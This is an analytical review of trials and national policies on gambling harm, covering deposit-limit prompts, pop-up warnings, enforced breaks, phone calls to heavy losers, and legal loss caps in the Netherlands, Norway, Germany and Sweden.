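The 888 sign-up trial gives the most direct estimate of how setting a limit affects spending. Jacob and colleagues used instrumental variables, which in its simplest form divides the change in spending by the change in uptake. If a new page persuades ten more people in every hundred to set a limit, and average deposits fall by £1, the estimated effect is a £10 fall for each extra person who sets a limit. This method works only if the page affects deposits solely by getting people to set limits. It would fail if, for example, the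 page made some people more careful without setting a limit.

By this method, setting a limit raised a person's deposits by an estimated 2.5% or so, with an interval of roughly −12% to +20%. That would rule out a 30% cut, but the estimate depends on the larger of the two uptake figures, a rise of 36 points. If uptake rose by only 8 points, as the report's text states, the interval would run from a cut of about 40% to more than a doubling, and we would learn very little from the trial. The larger figure is probably correct, because two separate results in the regression table agree with it.

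I therefore don't expect self-chosen limits to cut new customers' average deposits by anything like 30%, at least in the first few weeks. A smaller benefit is still possible, as is a large one for a minority. The result also applies only to people who set a limit because of the new page. Someone who seeks out a limit after a bad month may benefit more.

### Lower limits and lower losses

Other trials tested ways to improve the limits people choose. Bet365 used to offer customers a menu of limits that went up to £100,000. The Behavioural Insights Team suspected that such figures act as anchors, numbers that pull a person's choice towards them even when irrelevant. In spring 2020 it compared the usual menu with one that stopped at £250 and with an empty box. Customers in all three groups could still set a limit of up to £100,000.

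Bet365 invited 45,000 customers who had no limit to set one, and 1,731 did, about 4% in each group. The researchers converted each person's limits to daily amounts and used the lowest. They estimated that limits were 45% lower with the shorter menu than with the old one, and 46% lower with the empty box. The median daily limit was £14.30 with the old menu, £8.30 with the shorter menu and £7.10 with the empty box. Chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

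Among people who set a limit, deposits over the next 30 days were 4.4% lower with the shorter menu and 18% lower with the empty box, but neither difference was statistically significant. The team calculated that it would have needed 9,750 people with limits to detect an 18% fall reliably. Across everyone invited, deposits did not fall. The report still converts the 18% into a saving of about £1,020 a year per person, which is much more than the data can support.

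A lower limit may not mean lower losses, partly because many limits are well above what people deposit. A limit of £7.10 a day allows about £213 in 30 days, and £14.30 a day allows £429. The median customer in the trial deposited £100, and someone who deposits that much a month can usually do so under either limit, although a tight daily or weekly limit might block a single large payment. The new designs lowered the 75th percentile of limits from £100 to £67 a day, which still allowed about £2,000 a month. In the Australian text-message trial, more than half of the bettors who already had a deposit limit had set it to at least double their usual deposit, and one in seven had set it to at least ten times as much.

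A lower limit only helps if the customer keeps it. About 15% of bet365 customers who used the old menu removed their limit within 30 days, as did 16% with the shorter menu and 19% with the empty box. Those differences could be due to chance. But across the whole trial, people who removed their limits deposited an average of £768 in those 30 days, compared with £310 for people who kept them, so the people who removed their limits tended to be those for whom a limit mattered most.

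The Behavioural Insights Team tried to strengthen people's resolve in a further trial at bet365. It asked some customers to write down why they were setting a limit, and others to write advice to another player who was setting one. Bet365 later sent them their own words as a reminder, for example when they reached the limit or changed it. Of about 24,000 customers invited, 861 set a limit. Significantly fewer people set one when they had to write something, perhaps because of the extra effort. Those who wrote something and set a limit chose lower ones, about £2,400 on average compared with £3,000, but the writing task may have put off people who wanted high limits. Deposits over 30 days did not differ between the groups.

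Defaults and required choices deal with uptake more directly, because nobody has to volunteer. In an online experiment with 2,114 British adults, the Behavioural Insights Team showed people one of four screens for setting a deposit limit:

| Screen | Average limit chosen |
|---|---|
| Optional limit, empty box | £77, leaving out the 10% who set none |
| Required limit, empty box | £80 |
| Required limit, £50 filled in | £62 |
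| Required limit, £50 filled in, extra step to change it | £57 |

Requiring people to choose a limit meant that everyone had one, but it did not make the limits lower. The £50 default did lower them, even when people could change it by typing another number. About seven in ten of those who saw a default said that a deposit limit would make them feel more secure when gambling. But the experiment only recorded what people entered on a form, with no real money at stake, so it does not show what they would do after losing £50. The default may also have raised some people's limits while lowering the average, because someone who would have typed £20 into an empty box might accept £50.

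Requiring every customer to set a limit is unlikely to cut average losses by 30%, even if a tight limit cuts a customer's losses by that much, because many people will pick a limit they never reach. If only one customer in ten had a limit tight enough to cut losses by 30%, and all customers lost similar amounts, average losses would fall by 3%. That is still about 16 times what the Australian messages could have achieved on the same assumption, and a trial the size of Betfred's could detect it. Ivanova and colleagues propose a more direct test, which would randomly choose who must have a limit of a certain size. Such a trial would measure the effect of the limit itself, whether or not people can be persuaded to set one.

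## Experiments with warnings, enforced breaks and personal calls

Invitations to set a limit mostly fail because people ignore or decline them. Warnings, enforced breaks and phone calls reach gamblers who never asked for them. Researchers have tested all three on real customers, and the effects ranged from almost none to a fall of nearly a third in theoretical loss that lasted a year.

### Pop-up warnings

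A pop-up halts the game to show a message, which goes away after a few seconds or when the player clicks. Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions*, combined the results of 18 papers on pop-ups meant to reduce harm. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For behaviour, such as the amount bet or the speed of play, g was about 0.5 (95% interval 0.26 to 0.75). If results follow a bell curve, about 69% of the comparison group gambled more than the average player who saw a pop-up. For thinking, which included false beliefs and memory of the message, g was about 0.4.

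Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. Fourteen of the papers report only laboratory play, and seven used university students. Only two studied people gambling with their own money in their usual setting. Two followed participants up afterwards, for one and two weeks. Someone who stops playing in a laboratory gives up very little, and may guess what the experimenter hopes to see. Bjørseth and colleagues found no significant difference between laboratory and natural settings, but only four of their results came from natural settings, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

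The studies with real money show what an average of 0.5 can hide. In one of them, a gambling site told people that they had just played 1,000 slot games. After the message, 45 of 4,205 sessions ended, compared with 5 of 4,220 before the site introduced it. Players had become about nine times as likely to stop, yet 99% of them carried on. Bjørseth and colleagues list this among the studies with a g above 1, at least twice their average. A standard formula for turning odds into an effect size gives a similar figure:

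effect size ≈ ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π = ln(9.1) × 0.55 ≈ 1.2

The formula depends on how many times more likely an outcome becomes, so g can be large even when hardly anyone stops. A similar g in the laboratory and on real sites is therefore not very reassuring. The other real-money study compared the plain message with a fuller one, which added that few people play that long and that the chance of winning does not rise with time. The fuller message ended 1.4% of sessions and the plain one 0.7%.

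A pop-up's content may influence its effect. The pop-ups with the largest effects tended to show players information about their own gambling, such as a notice that they had reached a limit they had set, while those with no effect tended to show general facts about the game. But these results come from different studies with different players, so this is only weak evidence.

The Behavioural Insights Team's newer trial used a message at the top of the page, which people could ignore. In *GPRU Safer Gambling Messaging Trial*, Bokobza, Faluvegi and colleagues (2025) showed 4,532 British gamblers a mock gambling site and asked how much imaginary money they would bet. Participants saw either no message, an operator's real message about available support, a new message that used a rollercoaster to present safety tools as normal, or that new message plus a question about their own gambling.

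The rollercoaster messages raised people's average stated likelihood of taking protective steps in the next three months from 21.1% to about 24.5%. The researchers treat this increase as an upper bound on any change in behaviour. It was clear only among people with no sign of gambling problems. Among those at some risk, the average was 32.7% without a message and between 32.4% and 35.4% with one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

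About 8% of people who saw no message closed the site without choosing a game, compared with 14% to 17% of those who saw one. But the participants had come to answer a survey, not to gamble, so they gave up nothing by leaving. Among those who did choose a game, no message significantly changed the stake. Many people hardly noticed the messages, and one participant compared theirs to a website's cookie bar. Only 42% of those shown the operator's message remembered seeing anything about safer gambling, as did 55% of those shown the most memorable version.

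### Breaks that players cannot skip

An enforced break at least makes the player stop for a while. One theory predicts that the player will cool down, and another that the interruption will cause craving. Early support for the craving theory came from a laboratory experiment by Blaszczynski and colleagues, in which 141 students played simulated blackjack for 15 minutes. Those who then had to wait eight minutes reported more craving than those who waited three, and those who did not wait reported the least. However, the students did not play for real money, and 15 minutes is a short time to become absorbed in a game.

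Norsk Tipping makes its online customers stop for 90 seconds after about an hour of continuous play. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of longer breaks on 21,129 of these customers in April and May 2020. About 60% kept the usual break. The company randomly assigned the rest to a break of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, with or without a personal message showing their total bets, winnings and net result for the day. All the new versions had a logout button. The researchers measured how long players stayed away after the break ended, and compared how much they bet in the hour before the break and the hour after returning.

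| Length of break | Personal figures shown | Median further pause | Longest quarter of pauses | Median change in amount bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | No | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes or more | −19% |
| 90 seconds | Yes | 0.6 minutes | 2.6 minutes or more | −20% |
| 5 minutes | No | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes or more | −19% |
| 5 minutes | Yes | 1.6 minutes | 8.7 minutes or more | −20% |
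| 15 minutes | No | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes or more | −17% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 6.7 minutes | 45.5 minutes or more | −20% |

Longer breaks led to longer further pauses, but players bet about the same when they came back, however long the break was. The personal figures made no clear difference to the pauses or the betting. The fall of about 20% in every group is probably regression to the mean, since the break follows an unusually heavy hour. Every group had a break, so the experiment cannot show whether a break is better than none.

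The results count against the craving theory, but they don't show that players cooled down. Someone who has to wait 15 minutes may go and make a meal, and not hurry back when the break ends. Another group had a 90-second break with no countdown, and its median pause was 1.0 minutes instead of 0.6, probably because players didn't know when they could start again.

Hopfgartner and colleagues recommend 15-minute breaks, which keep the typical player away for about 22 minutes in total, compared with about 2 minutes for the shortest break. But they did not report whether people lost less over the whole day or month, and someone who stops for 20 minutes can make up the time by playing later into the night. They also counted each of the 156,989 breaks separately, although one player had 306 of them. This makes the results look more precise than they are, but it cannot explain such large differences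 in pause length.

*Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023), a second analysis, tracked individual players before, during and after the experiment. The 15-minute breaks had the largest relative effect on players who usually returned fastest. Their pauses grew by 1,863%, but only from typically about 10 seconds to a little over three minutes. Most of the effect disappeared once the 90-second break returned, and only players who had had at least ten of the 15-minute breaks still paused noticeably longer than before. About 97% of players in every group were still betting with the company after the experiment, so longer breaks did not drive customers away.

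A much longer break had a larger same-day effect. In August 2021 the casino company Skillonnet began imposing a one-hour break on British customers when they made their tenth deposit of the day. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after it. The share of customers who made no further deposit that day after their tenth rose from 27% to 68%. Skillonnet did not assign the break at random, but the rise was sudden and too large to be ordinary variation. Part of the rise was automatic, because a customer who made a tenth deposit at 11.15 at night could not make another before midnight.

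The benefit did not last into the next day, when about 59% of the customers deposited again, compared with 58% before the change. The share who placed a bet that day rose from 66% to 71%. Some may have been betting money that the break had stopped them from using. The records cover only Skillonnet's own sites, so they would not show any gambling that moved to other casinos.

### Teaching new players how the games work

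Many gamblers believe that a run of losses makes a win more likely. If such beliefs lead people to gamble more, correcting them should help. In *Educational interventions for erroneous gambling beliefs among Norwegian online casino players*, Arshad, Lakew and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 18,981 new customers of Norsk Tipping's online casino. On their third day of play, most were given a 49-second video or a three-question quiz, either as an option or as a requirement, and one in seven got neither. The quiz asked, for example, whether losing several times in a row improves the chance of winning next time.

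The company also randomly varied how it delivered the material. Some customers could skip it, some had to finish it before playing, and some had to finish it after closing their first game. This greatly affected how many people finished, but hardly changed customers' gambling in the following week. The medians in the table are calculated from the researchers' estimates and cover all of Norsk Tipping's games.

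| Material | Delivery | Customers who finished it | Median theoretical loss in the next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.6 kroner |
| Quiz | Voluntary, before play | 24% | 86.1 kroner |
| Quiz | Mandatory, before play | 99% | 76.1 kroner |
| Quiz | Mandatory, during play | 83% | 84.2 kroner |
| Video | Voluntary, before play | 7% | 77.9 kroner |
| Video | Mandatory, before play | 98% | 82.2 kroner |
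| Video | Mandatory, during play | 70% | 80.0 kroner |

The six groups given material had a combined median theoretical loss about 3% below the control group's, with an interval from 12% lower to 7% higher. They were also no more likely than the control group to take a break, exclude themselves, change their loss limit or test themselves for gambling problems.

Arshad and colleagues found a lower theoretical loss when the material was mandatory before play than when it was voluntary. People were randomly assigned to the two groups, so the difference cannot come from more motivated people choosing to learn. But the mandatory group's median theoretical loss was lower only for the quiz, by 10 kroner. For the video, it was about 4 kroner higher.

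The mandatory quiz group's figure was lower than the voluntary quiz group's, but this may be partly because the voluntary group's figure happened to be high. The mandatory quiz group was also about 9% below the control group, and a main analysis that pools all six groups could miss a benefit confined to one of them, so the quiz may have had a small real effect. But chance is a more likely explanation, because the voluntary video group's figure was almost as low even though 93% of its members never finished the video. The researchers also compared eight measures of gambling, and several of the differences faded over 12 weeks.

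Nobody measured the customers' beliefs, so the material may have taught them nothing, or they may have learned that losing streaks don't predict later results and gambled as before. There was also little room for improvement, since the typical customer had a theoretical loss of only about 84 kroner (roughly €8) a week. Norsk Tipping's other protections may have left even less room. *How Norsk Tipping prevents problem gambling among online casino players* (Hoffmann, 2023) describes a system that already combines mandatory loss limits, hourly breaks and calls to customers at risk.

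### A phone call to the biggest losers

The calls are the most successful part of that system to have been tested in a randomised trial. In *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (2020), Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues started with the 10,000 Norsk Tipping customers who had lost the most in the past year, the top 0.5%. From these they formed 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex, with similar ages and losses. They randomly assigned one person in each group to receive a phone call, one to receive a letter and one to receive nothing. The average participant was 53 years old and had lost about 88,000 kroner (roughly €9,000) in 2016.

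Norsk Tipping's own staff made the calls in 2017, after training in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's reasons to change. They began by saying that the company was contacting the customers who had lost most, "and you are one of them". They asked the customer to guess their net result for the past year and offered to tell them the actual figure. They then invited the customer to reflect on that figure, explained the available limits and breaks, and helped set them up if the customer wanted. The average call lasted six minutes. The letter matched the content of the call as closely as possible, including the personal figures.

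Jonsson's thesis, *Preventing problem gambling*, reports that theoretical loss fell over the first 12 weeks by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the group left alone. *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) followed everyone for a year and found falls of 30%, 13% and 7%. The fall in the group left alone is probably regression to the mean, so the effect of the call is closer to 23 percentage points than to 30.

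These percentages cover only the 596 trios in which the call and the letter both reached the right person. Staff completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 people assigned to one, and those who pick up and talk may be readier to change than those who don't. Both the call and the letter still did better than no contact when the analysis included everyone, reached or not, which removes this problem. But Jonsson and colleagues report a clear advantage of the call over the letter only for the 596 trios. If the people staff could not reach behaved like those left alone, the call reduced theoretical loss by about 15 percentage points across everyone assigned to it (0.63 × 23), far more than any message in the earlier trials.

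More than 93% of the participants were still customers a year later, so most cut down without quitting. People in the phone group were also more likely to lower their loss limits. The researchers had no record of gambling elsewhere, but Norsk Tipping had almost 80% of Norway's regulated market, so customers had less opportunity than in Britain to move their gambling to other companies unnoticed. The researchers also did not measure harm, so it is unknown whether the customers had fewer debts or felt better.

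Sweden's state-owned operator has since tried similar calls. *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator* (Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,420 customers whom staff reached with 1,504 whom they could not reach. In the next four weeks, 10% of those reached set a limit, compared with 5% of the others, and 11% excluded themselves, compared with 8%. The results agree with the Norwegian ones, but they are much weaker evidence because the customers staff reached may have differed from those they could not.

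Most customers did not mind being called. In a Swedish survey, *Responsible gambling through a motivational telephone intervention to high-risk gamblers*, four in five respondents viewed the call favourably and 8% negatively, though few of those contacted replied. Jonsson had expected more anger. Norsk Tipping's adviser Tanja Sveen told Science Norway, in *Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them*, that many customers were relieved to be given the facts.

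### Why a call might do what a pop-up does not

Attention may explain part of the difference. People click a pop-up away without reading it, as they can with a chatbot's break reminder, whereas a conversation is hard to ignore. But attention cannot be enough by itself, because nearly everyone who had to take the quiz before playing finished it, and their gambling barely changed, if at all.

Personal figures may matter more. In *New research*, Jonsson writes that customers asked to estimate their losses named only 20% to 60% of the true amount. A year's losses may therefore come as a shock, while the Norwegian break messages showed only one day's result, which could be a win. *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes a Canadian study in which people who had underestimated their losses later bet and lost less. However, the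 letter also gave personal figures, and among the trios whom both the call and the letter reached, it had much less effect than the call. Many people may never have read it.

A call also shows customers that someone at the company has noticed their losses. They may feel embarrassed or cared for, or expect the company to keep watching. The letter may have had some of the same effects, but customers didn't have to answer it. On the phone, a customer who doesn't want to change anything has to say so to another person. Both explanations are plausible, and the trial cannot separate them.

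Much of the call's lasting effect may come from customers lowering their loss limits. Staff could ask customers who had lost 75,000 kroner whether they planned to spend the same again next year. Almost all said no, according to Jonsson, and most of those were then willing to lower their limit with the adviser's help. Norsk Tipping's limits are binding, so a six-minute call could restrain a customer for months. A pop-up imposes no restriction after it closes, and the effect of longer breaks mostly disappeared when the breaks became short again. Lower limits would not explain the whole effect, because customers can raise them later, and some may simply have decided to gamble less.

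The comparison with pop-ups also somewhat favors the calls, which went to people with large losses to cut, while the videos and quizzes went to beginners who typically lost little. A pop-up arrives in the middle of a game, when the player may be least willing to think about stopping, whereas a call can reach the same person when they aren't gambling. An operator could test how much the limit matters by making the same call to all its heaviest losers and having staff offer to lower the limit for a random half of them.

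## Effects of mandatory limits imposed by law

A limit imposed by law applies to every customer of a licensed company, not only those who accept an invitation or answer the phone, so its effects should be visible in national figures. *Limit-setting in online gambling* (Marionneau, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules on online gambling in 30 European countries in autumn 2024. The law provided for limits in 27 of them, but more than half of those 27 only required companies to offer a limit to customers who wanted one. Seven countries set a maximum amount, though some of these maximums were narrow, such as the Czech one, which applied only to card tournaments.

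Without a maximum, customers can set any limit they like, and some companies have allowed limits of millions of euros a month. Most limits also applied to only one company at a time. Only Germany's limit applied to several competing companies together. Limits in Norway and Finland covered the legal online market because those countries left online gambling to monopolies.

### The Dutch rules of October 2024

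The Netherlands has some of the most detailed evidence on the effects of tighter legal limits. Its gambling regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit (Ksa), receives betting data from every licensed online operator and has compared the months before and after two new rules took effect on 1 October 2024.

A Dutch rule makes it harder to choose a high deposit limit. Customers have to set a limit before they can play, and anyone who wants more than €350 a month, or €150 if they are under 24, must now contact the operator.

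The other rule is closer to a cap on net deposits, meaning deposits minus withdrawals. If a customer's net deposits pass €700 in a calendar month, or €300 for someone under 24, the regulator expects the operator to block further deposits until the next month. The operator may lift the block if it has reason to think the customer can afford the losses. A customer aged 24 or over who deposits €900 and withdraws €250 in a month has net deposits of €650 and can keep depositing.

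A cap on net deposits comes close to a cap on losses. Leaving bonuses aside:

loss in a month = net deposits + balance at the start − balance at the end

Someone who starts the month with an empty account therefore cannot lose more than €700 before the block, but a person with €2,000 in winnings already in the account can lose those too.

### What happened to losses

Ksa's *Measurement of effects on online gambling* covers 29 operators up to May 2025. It compares losses per account in the eight months after the change with those in the eight months before.

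| Measure | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss per account | €116 | €81 |
| Accounts losing more than €1,000 a month | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Share of operators' revenue from those accounts | 74% | 21% |
| Customers whose net deposits passed the threshold | 9.7% | 3.8% in October 2024, 2.2% in March 2025 |

The share of new customers who set a limit above €350 (or €150) also fell, from a large majority to less than half. So having to ask for a high limit influenced far more people than the messages in the Australian and British trials did.

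These before-and-after comparisons have no control group, but the pattern of losses is strong evidence that the rules had an effect. After October 2024, more accounts than before lost about €300 or €700 in a month, the two amounts at which the block takes effect. A change in fashion or a quiet football season could lower losses generally, but it would not make them cluster at those amounts. The share of accounts losing less than €100 hardly changed, so the rules had little effect on light gamblers.

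The fall from 74% to 21% overstates the drop in losses. Before the rules, accounts losing more than €1,000 contributed about €86 of the €116 average (0.74 × 116), and the others contributed €30. Afterwards, accounts losing more than €1,000 contributed about €17 of the €81 average, and the others contributed €64. The contribution from heavy accounts therefore fell by about €69, but a rise of about €34 from the other accounts offset half of that.

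Much of this shift follows directly from the cap. An account that used to lose €2,000 and now stops at €700 moves into the lower group and adds €700 to that group's losses. If the three accounts in every hundred that left the top group now lose €700 each, they contribute about €21 of the €34 increase. The rest could have several causes, including heavy gamblers who were blocked on one site and continued on another.

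The regulator had to press companies to apply the block properly. In February 2025 it called them to account over how they tested whether customers could afford their losses, and the share of customers above the threshold then fell further. *KSA tightens rules on online gambling deposit means testing* (Evans, 2026) reports that the regulator updated its guidance on these tests again in July 2026. When customers can exceed a cap by showing they can afford to, the cap's strictness depends on the company's check, and the company earns more when customers pass.

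### One player with several accounts

The Dutch threshold applies to each account separately, and neither the operators nor the regulator's database can link one person's accounts at different companies. Before any company has to check whether a player can afford it, that player can therefore deposit:

number of accounts × €700

In early 2025 the average Dutch player used 2.4 accounts a month. With a threshold of €700 per account, that allows €1,680 a month. The table compares the Dutch threshold with Germany's shared ceiling.

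| Accounts at different companies | Net deposits before any Dutch check | German ceiling on deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €700 | €1,000 |
| 2.4 (Dutch average, early 2025) | €1,680 | €1,000 |
| 4 | €2,800 | €1,000 |
| 27 (every company active in December 2025) | €18,900 | €1,000 |

The Dutch rule is stricter than the German one for a person with a single account and looser for anyone with two.

According to Ksa's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026* (2026), 60% of players used only one licensed company in the second half of 2025, although the average over those six months was 3.2. The other 40% must have used an average of about 6.5, enough to deposit €4,550 a month without a check. The data come from a panel of around 6,000 people whose devices record the sites they visit. Only about 300 of them gamble online, so the 6.5 is based on roughly 120 people and could be well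 off. It still suggests that the limit is loosest for a minority who gamble with many companies, and some of them are probably the heavy gamblers it was meant to restrain.

At first there was little sign that people were opening extra accounts to get round the threshold, as the number of accounts per player stayed at about 2.4 or 2.5 in the months after the change. Then, between the first and second halves of 2025, the number of accounts in use each month rose from 1.29 million to 1.38 million, while the estimated number of monthly players fell from 540,000 to 500,000. That works out to a rise from about 2.4 to 2.8 accounts per player. Tupikova (2026), in *Ksa Market Report Shows Dutch Licensed Gambling Shrank in 2025*, reports that accounts rose again in early 2026 while player numbers held steady.

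The regulator's chair, Michel Groothuizen, thinks the affordability check may well be encouraging people to open another account elsewhere. *Dutch gambling figures suggests protection measures may have hurt channeling* quotes him as saying that the regulator had not yet seen this six months earlier. But the number of accounts may also have grown because smaller companies attracted customers with offers. The three largest companies' market share fell from 45–55% in December 2024 to 30–40% a year later, which would fit that explanation, though people spreading their deposits could also have caused the fall.

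Multiple accounts make the average loss per account a poor measure of success. If a man who lost €700 on one site now loses €500 on each of two, his total loss has risen by €300 while his average loss per account has fallen by €200. Something like this may have happened in 2025, when the average monthly loss per account fell from €77 in the first half of the year to €73 in the second, while the average loss per player rose from €117 to €124.

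The evidence for the rise per player is weak, however. Licensed companies took almost the same amount in both halves of the year, €600 million and €602 million. The average per player rose almost entirely because the estimated number of people who gambled during each half fell from 850,000 to 810,000. That estimate comes from a panel with about 300 gamblers, so chance alone could easily produce a drop of that size.

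The longer comparison gives firmer evidence. The average player lost €160 a month in the first half of 2024, before the rules, and the later figures of €117 and €124 are 27% and 23% lower. Losses per person on licensed sites therefore fell substantially, and most of the fall per account came from people losing less on those sites rather than from their opening extra accounts.

### Gambling on unlicensed sites

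A Dutch player who reaches the threshold can also leave the licensed market. Unlicensed sites do not block players, check affordability or use the national exclusion register. The regulator tracks this movement by measuring channelisation, the licensed companies' share of gambling, which varies greatly depending on whether the regulator counts people or money.

Channelisation is high when measured by number of players. In the second half of 2025, an average of 480,000 people a month gambled only on licensed sites, 20,000 on both licensed and unlicensed sites, and 30,000 only on unlicensed sites. About 91% of players used only licensed sites and 95% used them at least some of the time, down from 93% and 96% early in 2025. The small decline came mainly from a rise in the share of players who gambled only on unlicensed sites.

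The licensed share of the money was about 53% in the second half of 2025. Both figures can be right only if people on unlicensed sites lose far more on average than everyone else. Licensed companies took about €100 million a month from 500,000 people, or €200 each. If that was 53% of the total, unlicensed sites took about €89 million a month from 50,000 people, or nearly €1,800 each.

A ninefold difference is possible, since unlicensed sites attract people who want to bet without limits, but one of the estimates could also be wrong. About 30 members of the panel would have gambled on unlicensed sites, so the estimate of how many people do so is very uncertain, and these people may be reluctant to install tracking software. Unlicensed companies don't publish accounts, so the regulator infers their revenue from how often people in the Netherlands search for their names on Google.

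Those searches are the main sign that the new rules pushed people out of the legal market. Searches for the 100 largest illegal sites averaged 765,000 a month before October 2024 and 941,000 afterwards, a rise of 23%. The regulator concluded that the illegal market had grown. It later found that the extreme swings in its 2024 and 2025 search data came from three companies, and it suspects that someone manipulated their search numbers. Without those three, searches grew steadily, continuing an earlier trend. The 23% may therefore be too high, and part of the real increase would probably have happened without the new limits.

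Estimates of the licensed share have changed with the method. The oldest estimate in the table comes from Ksa's *Jaarverslag Kansspelautoriteit 2025* (2026), and the newest comes from Evans's *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (2026).

| Where the estimate appears | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report for 2025 | 51% at the end of 2024 | 49% in early 2025 |
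| Monitoring report, spring 2026 | 56% in the first half of 2025 | 53% in the second half of 2025 |
| Regulator's figures, October 2026 | 54% in 2024 | 59% in 2025 |

Older estimates show the share of Dutch gambling money going to licensed sites falling after the limits took effect, while the newest estimate shows it rising. The estimated level is fairly stable, at around half or a little more, but the disagreement about direction leaves unclear whether the limits drove money to unlicensed sites. The newest figures deserve somewhat more weight because the regulator has been improving its data, though another revision could reverse the direction again.

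### Taxes and football

The Dutch government raised gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later. The tax falls mostly on operators' revenue, and they can recover some of the cost by paying out less in prizes or offering fewer games. Either change would make unlicensed sites more attractive, so the tax increases could have caused some of the movement of players to those sites that has been attributed to limits.

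*Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (Ministerie van Financiën and Ksa, 2026) concludes that the effect of the tax cannot be separated from that of the new limits. This weakens the evidence on unlicensed gambling more than the evidence on losses. Licensed online revenue dropped sharply in October 2024, three months before the tax rose, and then stayed fairly level. The tax cannot easily explain that drop, although companies may have adjusted early. According to the estimates available in June 2026, the licensed share of money was also falling before the first tax rise.

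The "before" period also includes the European football championship in summer 2024, which probably raised betting and made the later fall look larger. But sports betting is only about a fifth of licensed online revenue, and losses per account fell in casino games too. As a rough comparison, licensed online gambling across the European Union grew by 11% in 2025, according to a commercial data company that the Ksa cites, while Dutch revenue was flat.

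Evans reports that the takings of licensed online companies rose again in the first half of 2026, by about 11% from the previous six months, to about €670 million. The regulator thinks the men's World Cup may have contributed. Sports betting rose from roughly €120 million to €163 million, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. The rest came largely from casino games, which the World Cup does not obviously explain. Total losses can still grow under a cap on each account if people open more accounts or if those below the threshold gamble more.

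### Norway's loss limits

Norway limits a customer's losses to 20,000 kroner a month (about €1,700) with each of its two monopolies, Norsk Tipping and the horse-betting company Norsk Rikstoto. Online casino games have lower limits of 4,000 kroner a day and 7,500 kroner a month (about €640). Players must also take a 15-minute break after an hour. In the experiment on Norsk Tipping's customers, breaks of this length kept people away longest. Marionneau and colleagues add that recent winnings of up to 20,000 kroner can count in the calculation, so someone who has just won may be able to lose more than the stated limit.

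Problem gambling in Norway has fallen since these limits began. Surveys by researchers at the University of Bergen found that 1.4% of the population had gambling problems in 2019 and 0.6% in 2022. Unlike Dutch account records, such surveys cover gambling in general, so a person who had merely moved from Norsk Tipping to a foreign site would still report borrowing money or chasing losses.

The timing makes it hard to credit the overall limit, though. Norsk Tipping introduced its limit of 20,000 kroner a month in 2016, but the share of people with gambling problems rose from 0.9% in 2015 to 1.4% in 2019. The limit is also very high. Even the heavy losers in the trial of phone calls had lost an average of only about 7,300 kroner a month, little more than a third of it. The limit would stop some of them in a bad month, but most gamblers with problems would never reach it. The casino limit of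 7,500 kroner is much closer to what heavy gamblers lose, so it is more likely to have had an effect.

Other policies changed between the two surveys. In 2020 Norway tightened its ban on payments to foreign gambling companies, which made it harder to move money to their sites. From 2021 Norway's media regulator could order television distributors to stop carrying those companies' adverts. Norsk Rikstoto's compulsory limits started in the same year, and the pandemic also disrupted gambling. With data from one country and a few survey years, no statistical method can reliably separate the effects of these changes.

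It may not make sense to divide the credit for Norway's results among its separate measures. Blocking payments to foreign sites makes a domestic loss limit harder to escape, and without that block the limit may mainly send the heaviest gamblers to those sites. The Norwegian figures are consistent with the whole package working, including Norsk Tipping's calls to customers at risk. They give little support for adopting the loss limit alone in a country with dozens of competing companies and easy access to foreign ones.

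### Germany's shared ceiling and Sweden's temporary cap

Germany has competing gambling companies, but customers cannot get a larger allowance by opening more accounts, a loophole that weakens the Dutch threshold. The sign-up page shows the €1,000 maximum only if a new customer tries to exceed it. This avoids presenting €1,000 as a normal amount, which was the anchoring problem with the old menu in the bet365 trial.

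The law also allows exceptions, under which the German authority can permit deposits of up to €10,000 a month, or in rare cases €30,000, for people who prove each year that they have the means. Anyone with a raised deposit limit must also accept a loss limit of at most 20% of that amount, so a customer allowed to deposit €5,000 a month can lose no more than €1,000. Customers with deposit limits above €10,000 must be at least 21 and are monitored more closely, and they can make up no more than 1% of a company's active customers.

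Germany's design looks stronger than the Dutch one, but its effect is harder to measure. Online gambling was illegal almost everywhere in Germany until the law took effect in July 2021, so there are no records from a licensed market without the ceiling to compare with later records. Marionneau and colleagues call for an evaluation because no other European country with competing companies has a binding shared limit.

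Players who reach such a limit may still gamble elsewhere. In the German survey described earlier, 42% of the slots players who said they had reached the limit also said they had carried on gambling elsewhere. Since the limit covers every licensed site, many of them had presumably gone to unlicensed sites or to arcades and other offline venues. The players answered from memory, and the survey cannot show how much they would have lost without the limit. Someone who loses €1,000 online and then €200 in an arcade may still have lost less than they otherwise would.

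Sweden's experience provides even less evidence about effects. In July 2020 the government capped deposits for online casino games at 5,000 kronor a week, fearing that people stuck at home during the pandemic would gamble more, and it let the cap lapse in November 2021. The cap allowed about 21,700 kronor a month (roughly €1,900), almost three times the Dutch threshold for adults. It also applied to each company separately, so a person who reached it could deposit the same amount again with a competitor.

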